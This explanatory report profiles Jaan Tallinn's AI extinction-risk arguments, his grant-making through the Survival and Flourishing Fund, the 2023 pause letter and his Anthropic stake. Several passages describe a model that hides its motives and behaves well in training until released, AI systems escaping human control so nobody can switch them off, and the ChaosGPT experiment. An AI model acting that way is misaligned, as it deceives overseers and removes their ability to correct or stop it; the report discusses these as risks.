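# Jaan Tallinn's views on extinction risk from AI and his role on the UN High-level Advisory Body

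## Tallinn's career and the organisations he founded and funds

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped write the software behind Skype and is now one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He is not an AI researcher, but people listen to him because he has a record as an engineer, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the companies building the systems that worry him, and funds a good deal of the research on how such systems might go wrong. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that TIME magazine put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists for funding this research. He also served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI from October 2023.

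In Tallinn's field, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Training is the computing process in which an AI model acquires its abilities. Halting it would leave today's chatbots running, because using a finished model is a separate process. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little or no human involvement. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system.

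### From Kazaa to existential risk

Tallinn graduated in physics from the University of Tartu in 1996, with a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping spacetime. By then he had been writing commercial software for years. He and two schoolmates, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu, had a small company called Bluemoon, whose *Kosmonaut* (1989) was the first Estonian game to sell abroad and earned them $5,000. By 1999 Bluemoon was facing bankruptcy, and the three took remote work with the Swedish telecoms company Tele2 at $330 a day each. The project failed. Tallinn then wrote FastTrack and Kazaa, programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, for two former Tele2 employees, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. Around 2003 the group used the same peer-to-peer technology for phone calls and created Skype. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought the company in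 2005.

Tallinn's next work came out of reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, on what would happen if machines became smarter than people. Yudkowsky argued that the human brain had so far been the main thing shaping the future and that this era was ending, an idea that was new to Tallinn. The two men first met at a café near San Francisco airport and talked for about four hours.

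Tallinn explained why he stayed with the subject in a conversation that the website Edge published in April 2015. He called himself a convinced consequentialist, meaning he thinks people should choose their actions by predicting which will have the best results. He therefore looked for where additional effort would make the most difference. Inequality and global warming were clearly important, he said, but he could not make a significant difference to either. Few people were working on existential risk and it had little funding, so the same effort should achieve more there. This argument weakens as more people and money enter a field.

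### Two institutes

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, grew out of a conversation between Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price in a shared taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, brought in Martin Rees, the astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, who had already written a book on how civilisation might end. The three founded CSER in 2012 to get academics from different disciplines working on threats that no single department covered, including AI, engineered diseases and extreme climate change. Tallinn provided about $200,000 in seed money.

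Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. Unlike CSER, which studies risks, FLI also campaigns about them and makes grants. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. In March 2023 it published a letter, which Tallinn signed, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

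### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates money

The best-documented part of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises him on which grants to fund. SFF took over grant-making that a Californian nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had been doing with his money. A rich donor cannot study a hundred applications himself, and advisers who decide as a committee tend to favour proposals that nobody objects to. SFF tries to solve this problem with a method it calls the S-Process, short for Simulation Process.

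Tallinn chooses the advisers, known as recommenders, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). For one round in 2021, he drew up a list of candidates and chose the final group partly at random. The first filter for applicants is a Speculation Grant, a quick advance from individuals whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked. According to SFF, more than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

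Each recommender then expresses their opinion of an organisation as a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do there. The curve can never slope upwards, and three numbers define it: the value of the first dollar, the amount of funding at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how the line bends in between. Recommenders read each other's notes, argue in a series of meetings and revise their assessments. Anyone with a conflict of interest declares it and cannot direct money to the organisation concerned.

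Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, setting how much he values letting them direct a first dollar and how quickly that value falls. Software then allocates the budget in small steps, which participants describe as $1,000 each. Each step goes through the recommender Tallinn values most at that point to the organisation that recommender values most, and both values then fall. Because money from every recommender counts on an organisation's curve, recommenders often find that someone else has already fully funded their favourite.

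In a hypothetical example, a funder gives out $500,000 in steps of $100,000, guided by two recommenders, Anna and Ben. Anna values the first $100,000 to charity X at 10 and each further $100,000 at 2 less than the one before, and sees no value in funding charity Y. Ben values the first $100,000 to Y at 9 and each further $100,000 at 3 less than the one before, and sees no value in funding X. Both value charity Z at 5.5. The funder initially rates Anna at 10 and Ben at 7, and lowers a recommender's rating by 2 each time that person directs a step.

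| Step | Funder's value for Anna | Funder's value for Ben | Who directs the money | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | Anna | X (worth 10 to her) |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Anna | X (8) |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | Ben | Y (worth 9 to him) |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | Anna | X (6) |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Ben | Y (6) |

X receives $300,000, Y $200,000 and Z nothing. A committee that averaged its members' opinions would have funded Z first, because Z had the highest initial average score, 5.5 compared with 5 for X and 4.5 for Y.

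The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system is generally meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about. For example, in 2025 Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, received a recommendation of $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. Three recommenders on a side panel, the Freedom Track, accounted for 97 percent of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. SFF had expected that track to direct $2–4 million in all, but it directed $14 million. As a partial counterweight, SFF added a simulated recommender whose curves average everybody else's, and this recommender accounted for $3.6 million.

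The process's output is only advice. In 2025 Tallinn could make final adjustments to the amounts, and a funder remains free to make grants that the process did not endorse. He delegates much of the judgement, but he chooses the delegates and makes the final decision.

### The giving record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a total for every round from the first, in late 2019, to 2024. The table shows these totals summed by year, alongside SFF's advance estimates. Data for 2025 come from that year's announcement.

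| Year | SFF total ($ million) | SFF's advance estimate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | 2.0 | 1–2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 3.3–4.5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 17–22 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 13–18 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 19–31 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 6–19 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 10–20 |

The totals exceed the estimates in nearly every year, and by a wide margin in 2025. The 2024 figure includes a special round of $4.1 million for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI chips that would let outsiders check or limit what the chips do. A government would want such devices if it had to enforce a limit on training.

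The largest recommendations of 2025 went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* ($2.0 million); the AI Policy Institute ($1.6 million); MIRI ($1.6 million); SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA ($1.5 million); and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong ($1.3 million). Palisade Research, the research training group PIBBSS and a centre at the RAND Corporation each got a little over $1 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of the total under AI and $2.5 million under biosecurity, with the rest spread across causes such as longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

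In 2020, Tallinn publicly pledged to give at least a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) set the minimum at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This was a cautious promise, since 20,000 ether would have sold for at least that much on any day of the year. In 2021 the low was $718.11, which made the minimum about $14.4 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports that he gave $22 million. By 2024 the low had risen to $2,100 and the minimum to $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in "endpoint grants", meaning money that reached the final recipients. Another $2 million went on administration and on software for philanthropy.

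Forbes put his total giving at more than $140 million in November 2026. The SFF rounds in the table come to $146 million, and Estonian World reports that about $150 million has gone through SFF to more than 300 projects, so the Forbes figure seems to count SFF money or something close to it. It is probably too low as a lifetime total. Tallinn reported giving $73 million in 2021 and 2024 combined, while the SFF rounds for those years add up to $43 million. Using his figures for those two years raises the $146 million total to about $176 million, which still excludes everything before late 2019.

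The $176 million figure should be lowered, partly because SFF's totals can include money from people other than Tallinn. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) names the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as a second funder that year. Also, $9.7 million of the 2025 total consisted of pledges that recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere. An estimate somewhere above $150 million seems fair.

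For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, again from Tallinn. Half was for the main track, with results due in September. The rest was for the two side panels and three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", each worth $2–4 million, with results due by the end of November. The climate round is surprising because in 2015 Tallinn gave global warming as an example of a problem where he could not make much difference. The fund says it aims to reach kinds of work that its earlier rounds passed over.

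### Dependence on one donor

A reader commenting on Tallinn's 2024 overview on LessWrong thanked him for funding what looked like "a huge portion of the quality-adjusted attempts to avert doom, perhaps a majority". If that guess is even roughly right, the budgets of dozens of organisations depend on one man's fortune and opinions, and their staff have reason to hesitate before criticising him or the companies he has invested in. SFF's rounds have also come to depend on him more. McCaleb was a co-funder in 2021, but Tallinn was the only funder in 2024 and 2025.

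Delegation helps less than it might because the field is small and the advisers come from inside it. Of the six main-track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares run MIRI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of CSER. The conflict-of-interest rule addresses the crude version of this problem, but not the tendency of people who have read the same essays to find the same projects promising.

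Tallinn and SFF have partly addressed this problem. Since 2025, applicants have been able to take part of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only against donations from sources other than Tallinn and the bodies he funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists a more varied funding landscape and greater independence for grantees among the scheme's goals. To make the option attractive, the software calculates how much outside money a pledge should draw in and scales up the applicant's curves to match. Tallinn described the scheme as an experiment to get applicants to raise money more widely, since SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". His concern was that too many applicants were competing for SFF's money, which is slightly different from a concern that there are too few funders. When another reader asked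 whether he had a plan for giving the money away before advanced AI arrived, he replied that he had none because he was too unsure of the timing.

MIRI was an early test of the scheme. It had a pledge of $1.4 million, matching donations one to one, and in December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in SFF matching, together 57 percent of the goal. The pledge brought in other people's money, but far too little to replace a large donor. MIRI then announced $10 million, again from a single very rich donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His gift was several times what all the small donors gave.

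## His public case that AI could cause human extinction

Tallinn gives this money away because he thinks people run the planet only as long as nothing on it is more capable than they are. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that chimpanzees have no say over the future and that humans are "working furiously" to lose their advantage over other species. He thinks a machine could take over without being conscious, as long as it was very competent.

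Two years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he described the spread of AI as delegation. Companies and armies hand decisions to machines because people decide too slowly. Delegating to a person already means giving up some control over the result, but a machine also keeps improving while the people who rely on it stay the same.

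### Training first, control afterwards

Tallinn calls the way companies make frontier models "summon and tame". A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model on a mass of data, examines the result, and then tries to control how it behaves. Programmers in the 1980s instead interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules, so they could see why a program made its decisions. Tallinn thinks developers have understood their systems less with each change of method since then.

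Taming is unreliable because developers can reward a model's behaviour but cannot see the motives behind it. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour, and training settles on one of them more or less at random. Tallinn compares this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them drives that serve that purpose much less well now than they did in the ancestral environment. He is most afraid of a model that detects it is in training and behaves as its developers want until they release it.

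This reasoning shows that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good motives. It does not show that the motives are bad, and the case for extinction needs some reason to expect that they will be. In 2021 Tallinn argued that AI with the wrong goals is probably easier to build than AI with the right ones, so a species only just clever enough to build either will probably build the wrong kind. He called this "the usual argument" and did not present it as a finding.

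Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the 2023 debate, is the opponent Tallinn mentions most. In Tallinn's summary, LeCun held that AI would not pursue goals of its own and that nobody would be stupid enough to give it bad ones. Tallinn answered by citing ChaosGPT, an experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. It failed because the model was too weak, but somebody had tried within weeks of GPT-4's release. LeCun was also confident that superintelligence was far off, and according to Chace in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Tallinn knew of no valid argument for that position. By 2026 Tallinn thought LeCun had retreated to saying that nothing bad would happen for about five years, though he admitted he had lost track of LeCun's views.

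Anthropic answers differently, arguing that some abilities appear only in the strongest models, so researchers need to have those models to make them safe. Tallinn takes this argument more seriously and said it made a lot of sense. But every training run also carries the risk the researchers are studying, and he did not know how many more runs would be safe.

### AI that builds AI

In 2023, Tallinn's clearest danger line was the point at which AI develops new AI better than any human researcher can. That was still mostly hypothetical, but by late April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he could point to coding agents that write the software for training their successors and AI tools that help design the next chips. He said that a process that speeds itself up grows exponentially, like a virus. To make the end point seem less strange, he asks people to imagine an AI company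 that replaces its employees with AI one by one, ending with the chief executive, and continues developing AI with no humans left.

Feedback produces exponential growth only if the speed of progress rises in proportion to the capability already reached. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, growth can be steady or slowing despite the feedback. In 2021, Tallinn discounted this possibility because people training large models told him they saw no diminishing returns to computing power. He concluded that humanity should count its remaining time in computing cycles instead of years, but allowed that the field might still get stuck.

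Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made the best case against this step in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Tallinn's imaginary company partly answers this argument, because a firm without staff has no human habits to slow it down, but it would still have to choose good research directions, which is an open-ended task.

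### Why nobody could pull the plug

Tallinn said in 2026 that the "main argument" is that AI may stop needing people. He is wary of detailed stories, because every added detail makes a story less likely, and he said that the one he tells most readily is probably not what will happen. In that story, the economy gradually shifts from serving people to serving AI. Robots build the data centres and later guard them. People who lose their jobs matter less to the economy, which strengthens the incentive to replace the rest. Data centres take land from farms because AI has no use for food, so people can starve without anyone attacking them.

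To those who would simply switch off a dangerous system, Tallinn replies that humanity tried to pull the plug on COVID and the virus is still going. He argues that people can unplug today's AI only because it cannot yet build and maintain its own infrastructure. He also allows for a quicker route outside the economy, and for a system that acts too early, when it can barely survive alone. In that case, events might look quite unlike the standard predictions.

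This part of the case is the furthest from anything observed. It depends on machines that can run power stations, mines and chip factories, and on governments and voters staying passive through a long and very visible decline. Tallinn's own examples are evidence against that passivity. He points out that companies could have made money from human cloning but did not, and that a great deal of deliberate work slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He cites both as grounds for hope, and they also suggest that the slow version of his scenario is one of the easier ones to stop.

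Some critics object to the priority he gives extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that existing systems already do concentrated harm, and that a society unwilling to address those harms has no reason to trust itself with future ones. Tallinn agrees that the other problems need attention, but he refuses to campaign on them as a more popular substitute because he doubts that solving them would prevent extinction.

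### The race

A company that stops alone drops out of the race, and the others carry on. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind once planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the lead time to work on safety. The plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all close behind or ahead. In 2026 Tallinn softened his view that companies will not restrain themselves. Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model, which he called the first serious counterexample, and at Davos that January Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both called for some kind of slowdown.

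If companies cannot stop, governments have to stop them, but many people doubt that governments can. Chace lists North Korea, Russia, crime syndicates and rogue billionaires among those who would ignore a ban, and notes that the necessary hardware keeps getting cheaper. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) adds that dangerous AI might soon require only a laptop. Tallinn concedes much of this but replies that the big labs will develop dangerous AI first, and that their training runs, like uranium enrichment, use too much energy to hide. Copying a finished model is much harder to police. He accepts that force might one day be necessary against a state or organisation that persisted.

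Tallinn rejects the argument that somebody worse will build advanced AI anyway, saying that a man who knows a murderer is coming for his family does not kill them himself. The comparison works only if everyone dies no matter who wins the race. Someone who thinks a careful lab might succeed where a careless one would fail still has a reason to compete, which is roughly the argument for Anthropic's existence.

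### Odds and dates

Tallinn's statements about likelihood go back to the taxi conversation that led to CSER. Improve the News' *Jaan Tallinn* supplies a line from 2018.

| Date | What he said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | AI likelier to kill him than cancer or heart disease (in pessimistic moments) | Conversation with Huw Price |
| September 2018 | The human economy will end the moment superintelligent AI emerges | Quoted by Improve the News |
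| April 2021 | AI is an extinction risk in the next 10 or 50 years | Future of Life Institute |
| April 2023 | 1–50 percent risk of a life-ending disaster per tenfold increase in training compute | The Cognitive Revolution |
| April 2026 | Timelines are "probably years, not decades"; about 80 percent doomed if he gave up his work on AI risk | Manifold |
| December 2026 | Extinction in the next few years unless people keep AI under control | BBC |

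Only Tallinn's 2023 estimate is precise enough to check. He gave a range of 1 to 50 percent, took the geometric mean of about 7 percent as its middle, and expected a tenfold increase every 6 to 18 months. After five or six more of these steps, he said, humanity would be "more likely dead than not". But at 7 percent a step, the chance of survival is still 65 percent after six steps (0.93⁶) and falls below half only at the tenth. The width of the range matters more than this error. Over six steps, the chance of disaster is 6 percent at the low end of the range and 98 percent at the high end. Such a wide range mostly shows that Tallinn did not know the risk, and that he thought even the low end too high to accept.

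Computing power has also proved to be a poor measure of AI progress. Chace reports that in 2023 Tallinn hoped the US government would ban models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports an Anthropic co-founder's statement that most of the company's 2026 models used under 10²⁶, which is less than ten times the proposed cap after three years of very fast progress.

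The 80 percent figure from 2026 is easy to misquote because it describes a world in which Tallinn stops working on AI risk and goes dancing instead. He declines to give a number for the actual world because he does not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He mostly defers to *AI 2027* on timing, and he funds its authors, so his dates add little independent evidence to theirs.

Tallinn has also appealed to the views of insiders, saying in 2023 that he had yet to meet anyone working at an AI lab who put the risk of the next generation of models "blowing up the planet" below 1 percent. He was describing his own conversations, and people willing to discuss extinction with a prominent campaigner are not a representative sample of lab staff. Later reporting suggests that such views are common. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), prompted by a resignation post by Anthropic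 researcher Jacob Coxon, describes leading researchers routinely discussing odds of 10 or 20 percent, sometimes far higher. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct.

Tallinn has given a reason to be cautious about what lab leaders say about extinction risk. Talented staff take the risk seriously, so a leader who dismisses it finds recruiting harder. He believes many leaders are sincere, but a leader could acknowledge the danger simply to keep the team's respect.

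### The pause letter and later statements

The idea for the March 2023 letter came up on an FLI call on 21 March, a week after GPT-4's release. FLI asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the labs would not. Tallinn took part in the internal debate over the letter's terms. He explained that lab leaders had often said a time might come to slow down but had never said when, and that the letter was meant to suggest "how about now?"

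Tallinn wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. The six-month limit was added to and removed from the drafts, and was finally kept for tactical reasons. China could not plausibly catch up in that time. If the labs agreed, they would show that a pause was possible. If they refused even six months, nobody could blame the refusal on an unreasonable demand, and the need for government action would be clear. He hoped the pause would bring research into how models work inside, better tests of what they can do, and some experience of living with GPT-4.

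Tens of thousands of people, including the head of Stability AI, signed the letter within days, compared with about a thousand for FLI's earlier letters. The leading labs did not pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion but thought governments needed to be involved, and Anthropic told Semafor that its policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn was disappointed in the labs he had funded, and he now takes the episode as proof that no pause will happen without government. The labs may have refused because of competition, or because they did not believe the next model was dangerous.

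In May 2023 Tallinn signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 he signed FLI's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. These conditions are closer to what he had wanted all along than the fixed time limit in the 2023 pause letter. After spending years talking to legislators and getting little from the current US administration, he told Manifold that he was turning towards building public demand for rules.

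### The BBC interview and Amodei's alternative

The BBC released a clip of Laura Kuenssberg's interview with Tallinn on 5 December 2026, a day before the full version was due. He expects "extinction in the next few years" under a condition that reports describe slightly differently. Dina gives the condition as people failing to keep AI under human control, while International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) gives it as governments failing to regulate. The second version is a bolder forecast because it leaves out the possibility that developers keep control without new laws. Tallinn also made a conditional forecast in 2023, when he said that without limits on large training runs "we're just going to die", though he set no date.

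Tallinn told the BBC that AI capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and that this process "needs to stop". He wants a moratorium on further training. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that existing models could stay in use while people prepare to take the next steps more cautiously. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks governments are more aware of the risks than before but have done little. He mentioned, as a sign of progress, that the Trump administration had blocked the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. But blocking a release does not undo the training, and it might not stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

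The BBC also reported the suspicion that big developers want rules to protect their lead, and that dire predictions are a form of advertising. The advertising charge fits Tallinn badly, because he was giving much the same warnings before these companies had products. The charge about protecting a lead is stronger. Under his moratorium, companies that already have frontier models could go on selling them, and no newcomer could train a rival. Tallinn holds a large stake in one of those companies, Anthropic. A halt would also deprive Anthropic of its next generation of products, so it could either increase or reduce his fortune.

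Amodei wants to slow the same feedback loop without stopping it, and he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. If new generations arrived every six months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half at most.

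Speed limits also require something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before the later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this measure misses the gains from the later stage and that a lab can make its score look worse without weakening the model. He also said that a cap on this measure alone would push labs towards the kind of training he thinks may be riskier. A halt on all training would not require choosing a number, but someone would still have to decide whether adjusting an existing model counts as training.

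Tallinn and Amodei disagree more deeply about what waiting can achieve. Amodei's 60 to 90 days are useful if testers can determine in that time whether a model is safe. Tallinn thinks tests reveal a model's behaviour but not its motives, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous. Asked in 2023 what would let him end a pause, he said the acceptable risk was above zero, since a comet could kill everyone anyway, and that he would want tests at each stage of training that gave "some kind of guarantees". He did not say what level of risk he would accept.

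## His investments in AI companies and his reasons for them

Tallinn bought shares in AI companies while warning about them. His biography for the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023 describes him as an active angel investor and names Metaplanet as his investment firm. By 2023 he had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor.

### DeepMind, Anthropic and Sequent

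Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis and two others founded in 2010. He also sat on its board, which gave him some formal power there until Google bought the company in 2014. Fortune (2020) cites an estimate that his net worth was $900 million in 2019.

A group of researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* dates the company's first funding round, of $124 million, to May 2021. Tallinn led that round, which normally means negotiating the terms and investing one of the largest amounts. He invested again in April 2022, in a $580 million round funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year.

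Anthropic announced the size of both rounds, but Tallinn's share is an estimate by Forbes, which puts his total at about $60 million. If that is right, he supplied less than half of the $124 million first round, because the full $60 million would be 48 percent of it and some of his money went into the second. His investment in Anthropic may also have been more than half of everything he had invested in start-ups by 2023, which would leave an average of well under $1 million for each of the others.

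He was still investing in AI companies in November 2026, when he backed one called Sequent.

### What the Anthropic stake is worth

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share, a first trade at $111.50 and a close of $97.17. Forbes valued Tallinn's holding at $18.3 billion at that close, about 305 times what he is thought to have paid. Dividing $18.3 billion by the closing price gives roughly 188 million shares, at an average cost of 32 cents each. By comparison, Anthropic's employees hold options to buy shares at an average of $2.91.

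The value of his holding changes with the share price. The table is calculated as if he has sold no shares, and its last row is based on a December report in Fortune that the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 188 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $15.6 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $21.0 billion |
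| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion |
| 4 December | about $120 | about $22.7 billion |

The shares also fell below the offer price between the first close and 4 December, so within about two weeks the holding's value rose from less than $15.6 billion to nearly $23 billion.

Tallinn's percentage stake is harder to determine because reports disagree about the company's total value. Cameron puts it at $1.27 trillion at the first close, and the Associated Press puts it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The higher figure is probably right. Cameron also reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion after opening at $111.50, which implies about 18 billion shares, worth $1.75 trillion at $97.17 each. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, gives $1.6 trillion at the end of the first trading week, which also fits the higher figure.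 At that valuation, Tallinn would own a little over 1 percent of the company.

His percentage used to be larger. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, each existing holder is left with a smaller part of the whole, which is called dilution. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. The new investors therefore got 6.7 percent of the company, and everyone else's percentage shrank by that proportion, so someone with 1.19 percent before the round had 1.11 percent after it. Dilution reduces an early investor's say in the company much more reliably than it reduces his wealth. In this round the holder's wealth did not fall, since 1.19 percent of $900 billion and 1.11 percent of $965 billion are both about $10.7 billion. The public offering added another 980 million shares and brought the same holder down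 to 1.05 percent, which seems to be roughly Tallinn's percentage now.

Almost all of his fortune now depends on Anthropic. Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), from a Russian-language Estonian business paper, put his total assets at €15.5 billion (about $17.6 billion) before trading began. At the offer price, his Anthropic shares would have made up nearly nine tenths of that, though the fraction is rough because the two estimates come from different publications. In Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*, the compilers of Estonia's rich list said he might have €25–30 billion in 2027, depending on Anthropic's share price. They assumed the company would be worth nearly $2 trillion. On Forbes's numbers the forecast looks too high, because 1.05 percent of $2 trillion is $21 billion,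 or about €18 billion.

### A voice in the company

Tallinn says he invested in Anthropic to have a voice in the company and to take the place of investors who do not care about the danger. He also says he did not want to speed the company up.

There is little sign that Tallinn has the power at Anthropic that he had at DeepMind, where he voted as a director. The Singapore biography lists the Center for AI Safety and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* among his board roles, but not Anthropic. His stake of about 1 percent is too small to decide a shareholder vote. Fortune (2026) reports that even Google, which holds roughly 14 percent, has a contract that caps its stake at 15 percent. In 2023 Anthropic also gave trustees with no financial stake in the company a growing power to choose its directors.

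Tallinn's remaining means of influence is private persuasion. The founders have reason to listen to him because he backed them before they had anything to sell, but outsiders cannot know what he has persuaded them to do or not to do. In the clearest public test of his influence, Anthropic did not sign the 2023 pause letter, which he supported. Anthropic's later delay of Mythos was closer to what he wanted, but he did not take credit for it.

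He also had the most bargaining power at the start. In 2021 a lead investor could have asked for written conditions, such as a limit on training or a requirement to stop if certain tests failed. By 2026 Anthropic could raise a thousand times his investment in a single round without him.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

"My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor in 2023. Whether he did so depends on how much others would have invested if he had stayed out. If they would have supplied $45 million of his $60 million, he displaced $45 million and gave Anthropic an extra $15 million, which made the company bigger or faster. His claims to have displaced careless money and not to have accelerated Anthropic are both true if others would have supplied the full sum, and both false if nobody else would have supplied any of it.

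Anthropic would probably have raised much of the money without Tallinn. Its founders had an exceptional record at OpenAI, and the first round also attracted Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. But Moskovitz cares about AI risk too, and Bankman-Fried, who provided most of the money in the second round, said he did as well. Some of the investors Tallinn displaced may therefore have been just as worried as he was. An investor who misses out on Anthropic can also put the same money into a competitor with less interest in safety.

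He is right that ordinary investors give extinction little weight. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, said he was far less worried about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures that cost money. Many investors like Malek have since bought into Anthropic. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each hold about $25 billion of its shares, more than Tallinn does, and Fortune reports estimates that Amazon owns a percentage in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 share index on 21 December, according to Dina, and funds that copy the index will then buy the stock regardless of their customers' views on AI. If Tallinn did keep careless investors out, it was for a few years at most.

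### Did the money speed up the race?

Anthropic had almost no revenue before 2023, when Dubach says it reached $100 million. For its first two years, investors paid for the researchers and the computing power. The first $124 million was tiny compared with later rounds, but nobody would have funded those rounds if Anthropic had not already trained a good model.

At first Anthropic behaved much as a worried investor would hope. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that the founders had a chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept Claude from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway, and Anthropic then joined in. Dubach writes that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in each of three consecutive years, and by May 2026 the company reported sales running at more than $47 billion a year.

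Critics conclude that safety-minded donors helped create one of the leading competitors in a race they wanted to prevent. Tallinn's own account supports them, since he says Hassabis meant to use DeepMind's lead to work on safety but lost it to competitors. Tallinn helped finance both DeepMind and Anthropic, one of those competitors.

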